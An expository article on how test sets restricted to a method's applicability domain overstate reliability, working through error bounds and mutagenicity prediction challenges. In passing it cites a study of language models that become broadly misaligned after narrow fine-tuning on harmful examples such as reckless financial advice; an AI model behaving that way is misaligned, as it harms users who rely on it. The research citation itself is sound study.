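# Test sets restricted to a method's applicability domain, and the safety claims drawn from them

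## What a score means when some inputs are left out

Researchers usually estimate how reliable a predictive method is by running it on a test set, a collection of inputs whose right answers they already know. The estimate applies to inputs that resemble the test set. Many test sets leave out inputs that the method will face in use, because the method was not designed for them or nobody could label them with confidence. Readers who apply the score to every input will then tend to overestimate the method.

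Clinicians often diagnose autism using a 93-question interview that can take two and a half hours. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*, Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012) trained a classifier that needs only seven of the questions and classified 99.9% of cases correctly. The training data included 891 people with classic autism and 75 who did not meet the criteria for a diagnosis, but nobody with other conditions along the autism spectrum, such as Asperger's syndrome. On two further collections of records, the classifier missed one of 1,976 people with autism. It also labelled as autistic eight of the 17 people whom the interview had classed as not autistic, and a second diagnostic instrument had placed all eight on the spectrum. The team also simulated people who fell just short of the interview's cutoffs. The classifier got 6.2% of them wrong,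 compared with 0.1% of simulated people whose answers came from the real non-autistic group.

The deployment population is all the inputs a method will be given in use, including those it handles badly. For the seven-question classifier, that would be everyone who comes for an assessment, including borderline cases. The applicability domain is the set of inputs for which the method's developers say it gives reliable results. An in-domain score is computed only on inputs inside that domain. Coverage is the share of the inputs of interest on which a method is scored or gives an answer.

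Chemists and materials scientists use applicability domains for models that predict the properties of molecules, but they define the domain in more than one way. Some include whatever resembles the training data. Others include the regions where the model predicts accurately, as Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) do in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*. The two definitions can give different results. Panapitiya and Saldanha found molecules whose structures placed them inside the domain but whose properties their model predicted badly. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* that no unique definition exists. An in-domain score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which definition was used.

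### The overall error rate and its bounds

Suppose a method meets N inputs in use. A share c of them lies inside the domain, and the method gets a share r_in of those wrong. Outside the domain it gets a share r_out wrong. The total number of errors is N·c·r_in + N·(1 − c)·r_out, and dividing by N gives the overall error rate:

R = c·r_in + (1 − c)·r_out

An in-domain score measures only r_in, the method's performance inside its domain. It equals R, the performance across all inputs, only if the domain covers every input or the method performs equally well inside and outside it.

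Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs lie inside a method's applicability domain. If the method is wrong on 3% of those and 25% of the other 400, it makes 18 errors inside the domain and 100 outside it. The overall error rate is 11.8%, nearly four times the 3% reported for the restricted test set.

Often nobody has measured r_out. As an error rate it must still lie between 0 and 1, and putting in those two extremes gives bounds on R:

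c·r_in ≤ R ≤ c·r_in + (1 − c)

In the example, the method makes 18 known errors inside the domain and could make from 0 to 400 more on the 400 inputs outside it, so R is between 1.8% and 41.8%.

| Error rate outside the domain | Errors in 1,000 inputs | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 3% (same as inside) | 30 | 3.0% |
| 15.5% | 80 | 8.0% |
| 25% | 118 | 11.8% |
| 100% | 418 | 41.8% |

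The width of the interval, 40 percentage points, equals the share of inputs outside the domain. Testing another million inputs inside the domain would give a precise estimate of r_in but would not narrow the interval. The economist Charles Manski has studied this kind of problem since the late 1980s under the name of partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) derives the same bounds for surveys with missing outcomes. He separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. Researchers usually get a single estimate by assuming that data are "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. For error rates, this means setting r_out equal to r_in. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. It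 is especially odd for an applicability domain, which people draw because they expect the method to do worse outside it.

The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but in 1977 he came to the view that bounds this wide are useless. They can be narrowed without assuming that the missing inputs are like the rest. If the method does at least as badly outside its domain as inside, the lower bound in the example rises from 1.8% to 3%. A small sample from outside narrows the bounds further. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 of the 400 excluded inputs and finds 25 errors. A 95% interval for r_out then runs from roughly 17% to 34%, which puts R between about 9% and 15%. No number of extra labels inside the domain could narrow the bounds this much.

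Comparing methods by their in-domain scores can also mislead. Suppose a second method errs on 8% of inputs both inside and outside the domain. Its in-domain error rate is worse than the first method's, 8% to 3%. Over all 1,000 inputs it makes 80 errors, while the first method makes 18 + 400·r_out. The totals are equal when r_out is 62/400, or 15.5%, and above that the second method is the better choice. We can't tell from in-domain scores whether r_out is above 15.5%.

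In the formula, c is the share of deployment inputs that fall inside the domain, which may differ from the share of a test collection that passed its makers' filters. If only 300 of every 1,000 deployment inputs fell inside the domain, the same two error rates would give an overall error rate of 18.4%.

### Where inputs drop out

Inputs can be left out before any data is collected. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* used questionnaire records from three countries. The 1,054 records from New Zealand came through a free mobile app, which probably attracted people with existing concerns. Of these, 69% screened positive, far more than the prevalence of autism would suggest. Nobody can count the families who never opened the app. When inputs are missing at this stage, c is usually unknown too, so even the wide bounds can't be calculated.

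In other cases the researchers have the input but lack a reference standard, the trusted judgement used to mark answers. These inputs are rarely a random sample. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examined how automated judges rate the safety of 26 small language models, found that ambiguous ratings cluster on harder prompts and on replies that are hard to interpret, so an evaluator who discarded those ratings would be discarding difficult material. How much this affects a score depends on how many inputs are excluded. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act safely once they are aware of a risk, leaves contested labels out of its main analyses and lists the exclusions for each model. The exclusions make up under 3% of samples for every model, so by the bounds above they could shift any model's rate by at most three percentage points.

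Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, put 142 questions about Australian clinical rules to 28 language models. For five of the questions, all about immunization, the official guideline gives no directive, so the right answer is that there is no settled answer. Epstein scored these five separately. The models stated a directive anyway in 82% of their answers to them, whereas every model got less than half of the main set wrong. Five questions are few, but leaving them out of the main accuracy figure removed a kind of question on which the models did unusually badly.

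Researchers also exclude inputs by rules they set themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as reckless financial advice. More reckless financial advice would show only that the training worked, so the paper leaves replies on the training topic out of its rate of broad misalignment. This rule lowers one model's rate from 0.337 to 0.226 and widens the gap between that model and a comparison model from 0.004 to 0.017. The paper reports the figures with and without the rule, which readers need to see how much it contributes.

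Finally, the method may drop an input by declining to answer, which is called abstention. In Epstein's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions. It was right on 68.8% of the questions it answered and 54.7% of all questions. Multiplying its coverage (79.6%) by its error rate on answered questions (31.2%) gives 24.8%, the share of all questions it answered wrongly. This is the formula's lower bound, and it equals the overall error rate only if whoever takes over the declined questions makes no mistakes.

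Broken output resembles abstention but is unintended. Evaluators differ on whether to drop it or count it as a failure. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), which sets out a way of scoring reviewers who look for faults in models, uses the "intention-to-treat" rule from clinical trials, under which a missing or invalid output counts as having missed every fault it should have found. In its worked example, one of two outputs is invalid. Dropping it gives a miss rate of 0.0, and counting it gives 0.5. Epstein excluded replies that a program could not read, but also calculated scores with them marked wrong (Claude Fable 5 would fall from 82.2% to 81.0%). He gave no score for another model, which returned 67 empty replies out of 284, because he judged that any score would rest on a biased subset of the questions.

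### Rules that need the answer, and rules that come after the results

Some exclusion rules use only the input. A rule that admits only molecules with fewer than 200 atoms, for example, can be applied to a new molecule as easily as to one in the test set. Other rules require the right answer or the result of running the method. Schultz and colleagues discuss a definition that counts a material as in-domain if the model's error on it falls below a threshold. The average error on materials selected this way is low by construction. Nobody can apply this definition to a new material without already knowing the property the model is meant to predict.

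Error-based labels are still useful for building a rule, as long as the rule itself uses only inputs. Schultz and colleagues use them to set a cutoff on how much training data lies near a new material. Panapitiya and Saldanha took a similar approach with a model that predicts how well molecules dissolve in water. They found the training molecules that the model predicted badly or erratically, looked for structural features that distinguished many of them from the rest, and turned those features into thresholds. They then tested the rules on 1,641 molecules that they had not used to set the thresholds. As the rules removed more of these molecules, up to 10.6%, the typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 1.04 to 0.90, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The identity above also holds for average squared errors, and it implies a typical error of about 1.8 on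 the removed molecules, roughly double that on the rest.

Their figures also suggest how much an answer-based rule can inflate a score. When they removed the 20% of training molecules with the largest actual errors, the model explained over 92% of the variation in solubility among the rest. Applying the structural rules to the separate test molecules raised the figure from 78% to 82%. The two results are only roughly comparable, since they come from different molecules and a different share was removed each time. But only the smaller improvement is available to someone predicting the solubility of a new molecule, because the actual error isn't known.

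Epstein's protocol treats any question that no model answers correctly as unclear, and excludes it. Such a question may well be faulty, but it may also just be hard, and hard questions are the most important to keep in a safety test. The rule also makes each model's score depend on which other models took part. When 15 models joined the first ten, some excluded questions were restored because a new model had answered them correctly, and they then counted as errors for all of the first ten. Those models' scores moved by up to about 1.4 points, though repairs to two questions account for part of that. By release 1.2, every question had been answered correctly by at least one model, so the rule excluded nothing.

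It also matters whether the researchers fixed the rule before or after they saw the results. Someone who already has the scores can choose the exclusions that best support a favoured conclusion, even without intending to deceive. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered his exclusion rules publicly before collecting data on six language models. He then dropped 2,696 of 62,808 records and explained why. In 2,000 of them, the provider had answered with a different model from the one under test, so they gave no evidence about the intended model. Excluding the 625 empty replies is harder to justify, because 519 of them had reached the length limit, and a user who received the same blank would count it as a failure. He kept replies that had content but no readable answer, and marked them wrong. He also reran the main analysis under 18 combinations of choices, including different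 treatments of unreadable replies. His central finding, that one way of splitting a task among several model calls lowers safety scores, remained statistically significant in all 18.

The same worry applies to pass marks. Epstein acknowledges raising his from 90% to 95% after seeing results. The leading model's interval, 87.1% to 96.0%, contains both figures, so the test can't yet establish whether the model passes at either mark.

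If users can't apply the exclusion rule to new inputs, they can't tell which inputs the score applies to, even if the rule was fixed before testing. The score itself is suspect, even as a measure of performance within the domain, if researchers chose the rule's cutoff after seeing the test scores, which can happen even with a rule that anyone can apply to a new input.

### The fault as a form of leakage

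Machine learning researchers called this error "leakage" before the recent wave of AI safety testing. The term ordinarily means that information from the test data has slipped into training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gathers reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found such errors in 329 papers, and sorts the errors into eight types under three headings. One covers failures to keep training and test data apart. Another covers models that use information they would not legitimately have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs as a clue to high blood pressure. The third covers test sets that do not come from the distribution the scientific claim is about, including those with data older than the training data, patients who also appear in the training set, or biased sampling.

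Restricted test sets are a form of biased sampling, and Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of machine learning studies of autism that exclude borderline cases. Those cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so a score without them is likely to be too optimistic. Kapoor and Narayanan call this leakage, which stretches the word because nothing need pass from the test data to the model. They use it because they define the fault as a mismatch between the test set and the claim. There is no error if researchers claim only that the same classifier, with the same score, can tell classic autism from its clear absence. Kapoor and Narayanan treat it as a separate problem when a result that is sound for one population does not hold for another.

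The problem has persisted since it was identified. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a later review of the field, finds that reported accuracies often come from small, curated datasets and fall when other researchers test the tools on outside data.

### When a restricted test set is sound

Restricting the test set is legitimate as long as the claim covers only the kinds of input tested, and someone or something recognizes the excluded inputs and deals with them when the method is used.

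Wall and colleagues partly met both conditions. For the first, they acknowledged that their data covered only people with or without classic autism, yet they proposed the classifier for finding people likely to have an autism spectrum disorder, which is a wider group. For the second, they suggested that the classifier's confidence score could flag borderline cases for closer assessment, and they meant the tool to set priorities for clinical evaluation. They could not tell from their data whether the flag would catch enough of those cases.

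Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 inputs, a check identifies the 400 outside the domain and sends them to the rival method, which has an 8% error rate. The first method makes 18 errors and the rival makes 32, so the overall error rate is 5.0%, lower than either method's rate alone. Now suppose the check misses a quarter of the 400. The first method handles those 100 too and, with its 25% error rate outside the domain, gets 25 wrong. The rival makes 24 errors on the other 300, and the overall rate rises to 6.7%. The 25 errors are silent failures, meaning wrong answers given without warning. Evaluators therefore have to measure the check's own error rate on inputs from outside the domain, which a restricted test set lacks.

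Handing the excluded inputs to people also has drawbacks, since 400 in every 1,000 is a heavy workload and people make mistakes too. But it is possible when the exclusion rule uses only the input or when the method gives no answer. If applying the rule requires the right answer, nobody can apply it during use, and the method will answer the excluded inputs along with the rest.

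## Toxicity models and the Ames mutagenicity challenge

Chemical regulators have asked for applicability domains for more than twenty years, and for one kind of toxicity, mutagenicity, they accept a computer prediction instead of a laboratory test. The predictions come from quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which estimate a chemical's effects from its structure. Honma (2020), in *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*, writes that about 100,000 chemicals are in industrial production, far more than anyone could realistically test on animals or cells.

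QSAR work is most developed for mutagenicity, the ability to cause permanent changes in DNA. For most toxic effects, toxicologists can find a dose below which the effect doesn't occur, but they assume mutagens have no such threshold because a single mutation could start a cancer. They therefore need to know whether a chemical is mutagenic even when people will be exposed to only traces of it.

The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which uses strains of bacteria that have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need. A technician exposes them to the chemical and counts the colonies that grow without the nutrient, since each colony descends from a bacterium in which a mutation restored the ability. Some chemicals become mutagenic only after the liver has processed them, so the technician runs the test with and without an extract of rat liver. Under a common rule, a chemical is positive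 if any of five strains produces at least twice as many colonies as the untreated control, with or without the extract. Running the test to regulatory standards costs more than $10,000 per chemical, according to *AmesNet* (Umansky, Woods and colleagues, 2026). Different laboratories get the same result only about 85% of the time, which makes the test an imperfect reference standard.

There are two main kinds of QSAR model for the Ames test. Rule-based models flag structural alerts, which are fragments that chemists associate with DNA damage. Statistical models learn from earlier test results which features tend to occur in mutagenic chemicals. Users can compare an unfamiliar chemical with a statistical model's training set, but if a rule-based model finds no alert, they can't tell whether the chemical is harmless or the rules don't cover it.

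### What the OECD asks for

In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, which coordinates chemical testing standards, agreed on five principles for validating QSAR models for regulatory use. A model should have a defined endpoint (such as the result of an Ames test), an unambiguous algorithm and a defined domain of applicability. Its developers should report suitable measures of how well it fits its training data, how robust it is and how well it predicts new data. If possible, they should also explain the mechanism behind its predictions. The principles do not specify how to draw the domain. Honma notes that they are not mandatory and that each country decides how to apply them.

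A model can satisfy all five principles and still be wrong about a particular chemical. The OECD's (Q)SAR Assessment Framework, now in its second edition, therefore gives assessors checks for individual predictions as well as for models. Assessors check that the user entered the right structure, the chemical lies within the model's domain, the prediction is reliable, and the result suits the regulatory decision. Domain and reliability are separate checks, so assessors can find a prediction unreliable even when the chemical is within the domain.

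### Four ways to draw the domain

The simplest method uses descriptors, the numbers that represent a molecule in a model, such as its weight or surface area. The developer records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training set. A new molecule is inside the domain if all its values fall within those ranges. This method ignores combinations of values, so it can accept a molecule whose weight and surface area are each within range even though no training molecule had both.

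Leverage, a measure from linear regression, takes combinations into account. Let X be a table with one row per training molecule, containing a 1 followed by the molecule's descriptors, and let x be the same list for a new molecule. The new molecule's leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The average leverage in the training set is p/n, where p is the number of columns and n the number of molecules. Developers often set the cutoff at three times that average. With two descriptors whose correlation is ρ, and with z₁ and z₂ measured in standard deviations from the training average, the formula becomes

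h = (1/n)·[1 + (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)]

Suppose a training set has 100 molecules, and weight and surface area have a correlation of 0.9. The leverage cutoff is 3 × 3/100, or 0.09. A molecule two standard deviations above average on both descriptors has a leverage of 0.05, so it is inside the domain. A small molecule with many heavy iodine atoms might be two standard deviations above average in weight and two below in surface area. Its leverage is 0.81, nine times the cutoff. The range method accepts both molecules if the training values for each descriptor extend at least two standard deviations above and below average.

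A third approach compares the new molecule with individual training molecules. Chemists first convert each molecule into a fingerprint, a record of which small fragments it contains. If one molecule has a fragments, another has b, and they share s, their Tanimoto similarity is

T = s/(a + b − s)

Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number of different fragments in the two together. Suppose a new molecule has 40 fragments, a training molecule has 50, and they share 30. Their similarity is 30/60, or 0.50. If they shared 34, it would be 34/56, or 0.61. The developer sets a minimum for the new molecule's similarity to the closest training molecule, or for its average similarity to several. If this training molecule is the closest and the minimum is 0.60, the new molecule is outside the domain with 30 shared fragments and inside it with 34.

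Molecules with similar structures can differ in mutagenicity. *A local QSAR model based on the stability of nitrenium ions* (Furukawa, Ono and colleagues, 2022) examines, among other known chemicals, three versions of aniline with one added methyl group. Only the version with the methyl group next to the amine is a mutagen. A similarity rule could place all three well inside a model's applicability domain without helping the model distinguish them.

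Developers can also train several models and withhold a prediction when the models' outputs differ too much. If nine of ten models classify a molecule as mutagenic, the developer accepts the prediction. If the split is six to four, the developer treats the molecule as outside the domain. Unlike the other methods, this measures uncertainty in the predictions. But models trained on similar data may all make the same wrong prediction.

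Whether a molecule gets a prediction can depend on the tool. Furukawa and colleagues at the drug company Mitsubishi Tanabe ran four commercial tools on 85 of the company's own aromatic amines, a class of chemicals common in drug manufacture. Derek Nexus and a rule-based tool from the CASE Ultra package gave predictions for all 85. A statistical CASE Ultra tool gave inconclusive results for 19. Leadscope, another statistical tool, gave inconclusive results for nine and placed six outside its domain. The tools differ in their models as well as their domain rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Full coverage also doesn't show that a tool is accurate, since Derek Nexus missed 33 of the 51 mutagens.

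### The first Ames/QSAR challenge

Developers had usually used published Ames results both to build their tools and to test them. *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity* (Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2019) describes drug companies' tests of the tools on unpublished chemicals. In a study at Roche, four tools correctly identified 65% to 85% of the mutagens in public data but only 17% to 43% of those in data that included the company's own. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, rose from 66–75% to 73–86%. The company's data contained far fewer mutagens, so a tool could miss most of them and still be right about most chemicals.

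Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences had many Ames test results that the developers of prediction tools had never seen. Japanese law requires an Ames test for any new chemical that a company makes or imports above 100 kg a year, and most of the results are confidential. From 2014 to 2017 the institute used these results to run the Ames/QSAR International Challenge Project, in which 12 vendors from seven countries entered 17 tools. It sent out the structures of 12,140 chemicals in three phases. The vendors returned their predictions, and the institute scored them, then released the test results so that vendors could improve their tools before the next phase.

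The organizers removed mixtures, polymers, metals and duplicates from the government's list of 20,761 chemicals, leaving 58% of the entries. The exclusion is legitimate because most QSAR models need a single defined structure, and a user can recognize a polymer or a mixture without knowing its Ames result. But the scores do not apply to every new industrial chemical.

The vendors could also leave chemicals unanswered, and the institute calculated each tool's scores only from those it had answered.

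| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 3,902 | 3,829 | 4,409 |
| Average sensitivity | 56.7% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Average specificity | 77.7% | 84.2% | 79.9% |
| Average coverage | 91.4% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| Range of coverage | 57.7–100% | 22.7–100% | 74.5–100% |

Average sensitivity hardly changed over the three phases, and most of the gain in average specificity from Phase I to Phase II was lost by Phase III. Honma and colleagues still conclude that all the tools improved considerably, and suggest that the Phase III chemicals were harder to predict. Most were missing from the main public registry, and 240 had a molecular weight above 800, compared with 41 in Phase II. Since the tools and the chemicals both changed between phases, we can't tell from the averages how much the tools improved.

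### The tool that answered 22.7%

ADMEWORKS, a statistical tool from Fujitsu Kyushu Systems, has the lowest coverage in the table. It first checks for certain alerts that determine the prediction on their own. If it finds none, it runs two models, one with high sensitivity and one with high specificity, and gives a prediction only if they agree. In Phase II it gave predictions for about 869 of the 3,829 chemicals, and 74.7% of them were correct. It therefore made about 220 errors and made no prediction for 2,960 chemicals. By the bounds in the previous section, its error rate over the whole set could be anything from 5.7% to 83.0%.

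Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 562 of the Phase II chemicals were mutagens. A program that classified every chemical as non-mutagenic would have been right 85.3% of the time. Derek Nexus, which made a prediction for every chemical, was right 84.8% of the time, but it was far more useful than such a program because it identified 54.3% of the mutagens.

The published figures also allow a rough count of the mutagens that each tool caught. If p is the share of mutagens among the chemicals a tool answered, then

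accuracy = p·sensitivity + (1 − p)·specificity

ADMEWORKS had a sensitivity of 55.4% and a specificity of 79.3%, which makes p about 19%. It gave predictions for about 167 mutagens, correctly flagging 93 and wrongly classifying 74 as non-mutagenic. It gave no prediction for the other 395, so its sensitivity over all the mutagens in the phase was between 16% and 87%. The last column below gives the same calculation for other tools, counting only the mutagens each tool flagged.

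| Tool in Phase II | Coverage | Sensitivity on answered chemicals | Share of all 562 mutagens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Nexus | 100% | 54.3% | 54% |
| Symmetry | 99.9% | 61.9% | 62% |
| TIMES_AMES, all predictions | 98.0% | 47.5% | about 47% |
| CASE Ultra, statistical | 65.3% | 72.1% | about 50% |
| ADMEWORKS | 22.7% | 55.4% | about 16% |
| TIMES_AMES, in-domain only | 18.0% | 51.0% | about 9% |

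The statistical CASE Ultra tool had the highest sensitivity of any tool in the phase, but it flagged fewer mutagens than Derek Nexus or Symmetry. Its sensitivity had been only 52.9% in Phase I, when it answered 90.5% of the chemicals. It flagged a similar share of all mutagens in both phases, about 48% and 50%, so most of its apparent gain of 19 points came from answering fewer chemicals. Answering fewer isn't necessarily a fault, because a laboratory can test the rest. But a buyer who compared the published sensitivities would not learn that a third of the chemicals still needed testing.

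### The second challenge

The institute ran a second challenge from 2020 to 2022, with 21 teams from 11 countries. More of the teams came from universities than in the first, and several used deep learning. The teams could train on the roughly 12,000 chemicals from the first challenge, and then predicted results for 1,589 new ones. The organizers chose these from 5,303 newly registered chemicals, again removing polymers, mixtures and the like, so the test set was 30% of the list.

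*Evaluation of QSAR models for predicting mutagenicity* (Furuhama, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2023) reports an average sensitivity of 46.3% for the models that the teams chose as their best before seeing the results. When the teams chose again afterwards, the average rose to 52.0%. One team switched from a model that caught 20.0% of the mutagens to one that caught 64.7%. Only the first average estimates the sensitivity a user would have got, because the second benefits from hindsight, even though all the models existed before the results came out. Choosing an exclusion rule after seeing scores gives researchers the same advantage.

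Models from the nine teams that had taken part in the first challenge averaged 56.2% sensitivity, compared with 38.8% for models from the 12 newcomers. Furuhama and colleagues take this as evidence that taking part had helped. But the returning teams' models made predictions for only 84.2% of the chemicals on average, while the newcomers' models made predictions for over 99%. If each model skipped mutagens as often as other chemicals, and every skipped mutagen is counted as a miss, the returning teams' average falls to about 47%, against 39% for the newcomers, and their lead shrinks from 17 points to eight.

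### One tool scored inside and outside its domain

Nobody knows how well most tools would have done on the chemicals they left out. TIMES_AMES, a rule-based tool from Bourgas University in Bulgaria, is an exception because its developers submitted predictions for nearly all the chemicals and marked which ones lay inside its domain. The organizers could therefore score it on all its predictions and on the in-domain ones alone. The out-of-domain error rates below come from subtracting the in-domain errors from the total.

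| Trial | Share inside domain | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Sensitivity inside | Sensitivity on all answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First challenge, Phase I | 14.5% | 18.2% | 28% | 49.5% | 50.4% |
| First challenge, Phase II | 18.0% | 12.9% | 24% | 51.0% | 47.5% |
| First challenge, Phase III | 9.7% | 19.0% | 27% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Second challenge | 35.9% | 15.8% | 25% | 58.0% | 52.1% |

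The domain did separate easier chemicals from harder ones, since the error rate outside it was 1.4 to 1.8 times the rate inside in every trial. But the improvement inside came mostly from fewer false alarms. In two of the four trials, the tool was slightly worse at catching mutagens inside its domain than overall. It did catch a much larger share of the strongest mutagens there, for example 80.0% against 60.5% in Phase II. The domain helps much less with confirming that a chemical is harmless than with reducing the overall error rate, because the tool still passes about half of the mutagens inside it as harmless.

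The choice of score also affected how the tool compared with other models. Furuhama and colleagues named it one of three well-adjusted models in the second challenge, partly because of its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Its F1 score was 51.1% inside the domain, well above the 42.2% average for all 21 models. On all 1,589 chemicals, it was 41.8%, just below that average. Furuhama and colleagues give the 41.8% figure in a note to their results and say that any further challenge should discuss coverage.

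### Correcting the scores for coverage

Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, tried to compare all the models on an equal basis. The analysis treated each model in each phase as a separate case, 109 in all, and looked for a relation between coverage and performance among the 76 that did not make a prediction for every chemical. Models with lower coverage tended to score better. The correlation between coverage and the F1 score was −0.37, so coverage accounts for about 14% of the variation in F1.

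Uesawa then used the fitted line to estimate what each model would have scored at full coverage. ChemTunes, a deep-learning model, had an F1 score of 53.8% while making predictions for 80.9% of the chemicals, and the correction lowers its score to 46.4%. The top four models came from Uesawa's own university, Meiji Pharmaceutical University. They made predictions for every chemical, so their scores needed no correction, but their position relative to models such as ChemTunes depends on the correction.

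TIMES_AMES provides a rough check on the method because its scores at both levels of coverage are known. For the second challenge, Uesawa's line implies that restricting the tool to its domain raises its F1 score by about ten points, and the actual rise was 9.3. For Phase II of the first challenge, the line implies a rise of about seven points, and the actual rise was about 15. The correction is about the right size on average but can be badly off for a particular trial.

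The line also implies that the best model's F1 score would jump from 52.8% to 59.2% if it left out the hardest 10% of chemicals, then rise only to 63.1% if it left out 70%. The jump is more likely a product of the fit than a sign, as Uesawa infers, that a small group of chemicals is especially hard to predict. Uesawa rescaled coverage to make its distribution closer to a bell curve, and on the new scale the stretch from 90% to 100% coverage is longer than the stretch from 30% to 90%. The fit also excluded the models with exactly 100% coverage, the ones that could have shown whether the jump was real.

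### Predicting chemicals unlike the training set

AmesNet, the model that Umansky and colleagues published in June 2026, takes as inputs the molecule, the bacterial strain and the presence or absence of liver extract. Its developers at the company Model Medicines set out to make predictions for unfamiliar chemicals, and they measured how unfamiliar each test chemical was by its highest Tanimoto similarity to any training molecule. In their main test set, 51% of the chemicals fell below 0.50, 70% below 0.60 and 78% below 0.65. In a second test set, the figures were 61%, 78% and 85%.

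They still scored AmesNet on all of these chemicals. Its sensitivity on the main set was 0.72 and its specificity was 0.89, which they take as support for its ability to handle chemicals far from its training data. A strict domain cutoff at a similarity of 0.65 would have kept only 22% of the test set, and a score on that part would be less informative about new chemicals than the overall score. But the overall score averages over familiar and unfamiliar chemicals, so a user can't judge from it how far to trust a prediction for a molecule whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.40.

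Umansky and colleagues compare AmesNet's sensitivity of 0.72 with the average of 0.46 in the second challenge, but the two figures come from different tests. The new test scores each combination of strain and liver extract separately, while the challenge used one overall result per chemical. DeepAmes, a model developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, had a sensitivity of 0.47 in the challenge and 0.69 when Umansky and colleagues rebuilt it for the new test. AmesNet's sensitivity is only slightly higher than that, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.68–0.76 for AmesNet and 0.64–0.73 for DeepAmes). AmesNet leads more clearly on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, at 0.81 to 0.76.

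Some methods give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, but they may still need a separate applicability domain. Conformal prediction, for example, produces a range that should contain the true value a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. This guarantee holds if new molecules come from the same distribution as the calibration molecules. For a very different molecule, the prediction may be worse and the range may also be too narrow. If 90% ranges contain the true value only 75% of the time, a user who relies on them will be overconfident.

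Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, tested whether a simple domain check could detect this problem. Their check uses only the structural similarity between a new molecule and its nearest neighbours in the training data. They applied it to public collections and to data from the agrochemical company Syngenta, concentrating on test sets that differed from the training data because the chemicals were newer or came from separate structural clusters. In most cases, the uncertainty estimates were more reliable, on average, for molecules inside the domain than for those outside. A domain check can therefore warn users of unreliable uncertainty estimates, which they could not identify from the estimates alone. Hosni and colleagues do not claim that their way of defining the domain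 is the best for every dataset.

### Out-of-domain results in drug approval

Drugs often contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacture. An impurity may be too scarce or too unstable to isolate and test. In 2014 drug regulators and industry adopted an international guideline, ICH M7, that lets companies assess such impurities with QSAR models. It was the first international guideline to accept these models in place of a biological test for judging risks to human health.

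A company must use two models, one rule-based and one statistical. If both predict that the impurity is not a mutagen, the company needs no further testing. A positive result from either counts as a sign of risk. If the two conflict, or if the chemical is outside a model's domain, an expert reviews the case and draws a conclusion. An out-of-domain result therefore never counts as a negative. The expert review meets the second condition for a sound restriction, that excluded inputs go to someone or something able to handle them.

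Honma notes that the guideline describes no strategy for the expert review, and that toxicologists in Japan have held yearly workshops to develop one. Furukawa and colleagues illustrate what a review can involve with 2-amino-5-chlorobenzotrifluoride, an aromatic amine. In an earlier report, a rule-based model had classified it as non-mutagenic and a statistical model had classified it as a mutagen. Aromatic amines damage DNA after the body turns them into a reactive ion, so Furukawa and colleagues calculated how stable that ion would be. One of the chemical's side groups makes the ion much less stable, which suggests that the chemical is not a mutagen, and the Ames test was negative. They caution that the calculation is hard to interpret when the result is close to zero, and it misclassified two of the known mutagens they examined.

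Companies can choose which tools they use to predict mutagenicity. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* lists more than twenty commercial or free ones, and Honma says that any tool that follows the OECD principles is acceptable. The choice affects how often an expert has to review a result. Of Mitsubishi Tanabe's 85 amines, 15 would have needed review with Leadscope because it gave no clear answer, while none would have needed it for that reason with Derek Nexus.

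Two models also give less protection than their separate scores suggest, because they tend to miss the same chemicals. The first challenge included 672 strong mutagens, and 18 of them got no positive prediction from any of the 17 tools. On average, the tools caught about 70% of the strong mutagens. If they had missed chemicals independently, the chance of all 17 missing a given mutagen would have been about one in a billion. Some of the 18 may not be mutagens, since Honma and colleagues report that experts suspected impurities in some samples. For any that are mutagens, two negative predictions would have ended the assessment without a review.

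### The arguments for and against domains

The argument for a domain is that without one, people will use a model on chemicals for which it doesn't work. In the Roche study, every tool's sensitivity fell below 50% on data that included the company's own chemicals, a drop that users could not have seen from the published scores. A domain gives users a warning before anyone has tested the new chemical, and the TIMES_AMES results show that even an imperfect domain can identify chemicals with markedly higher error rates.

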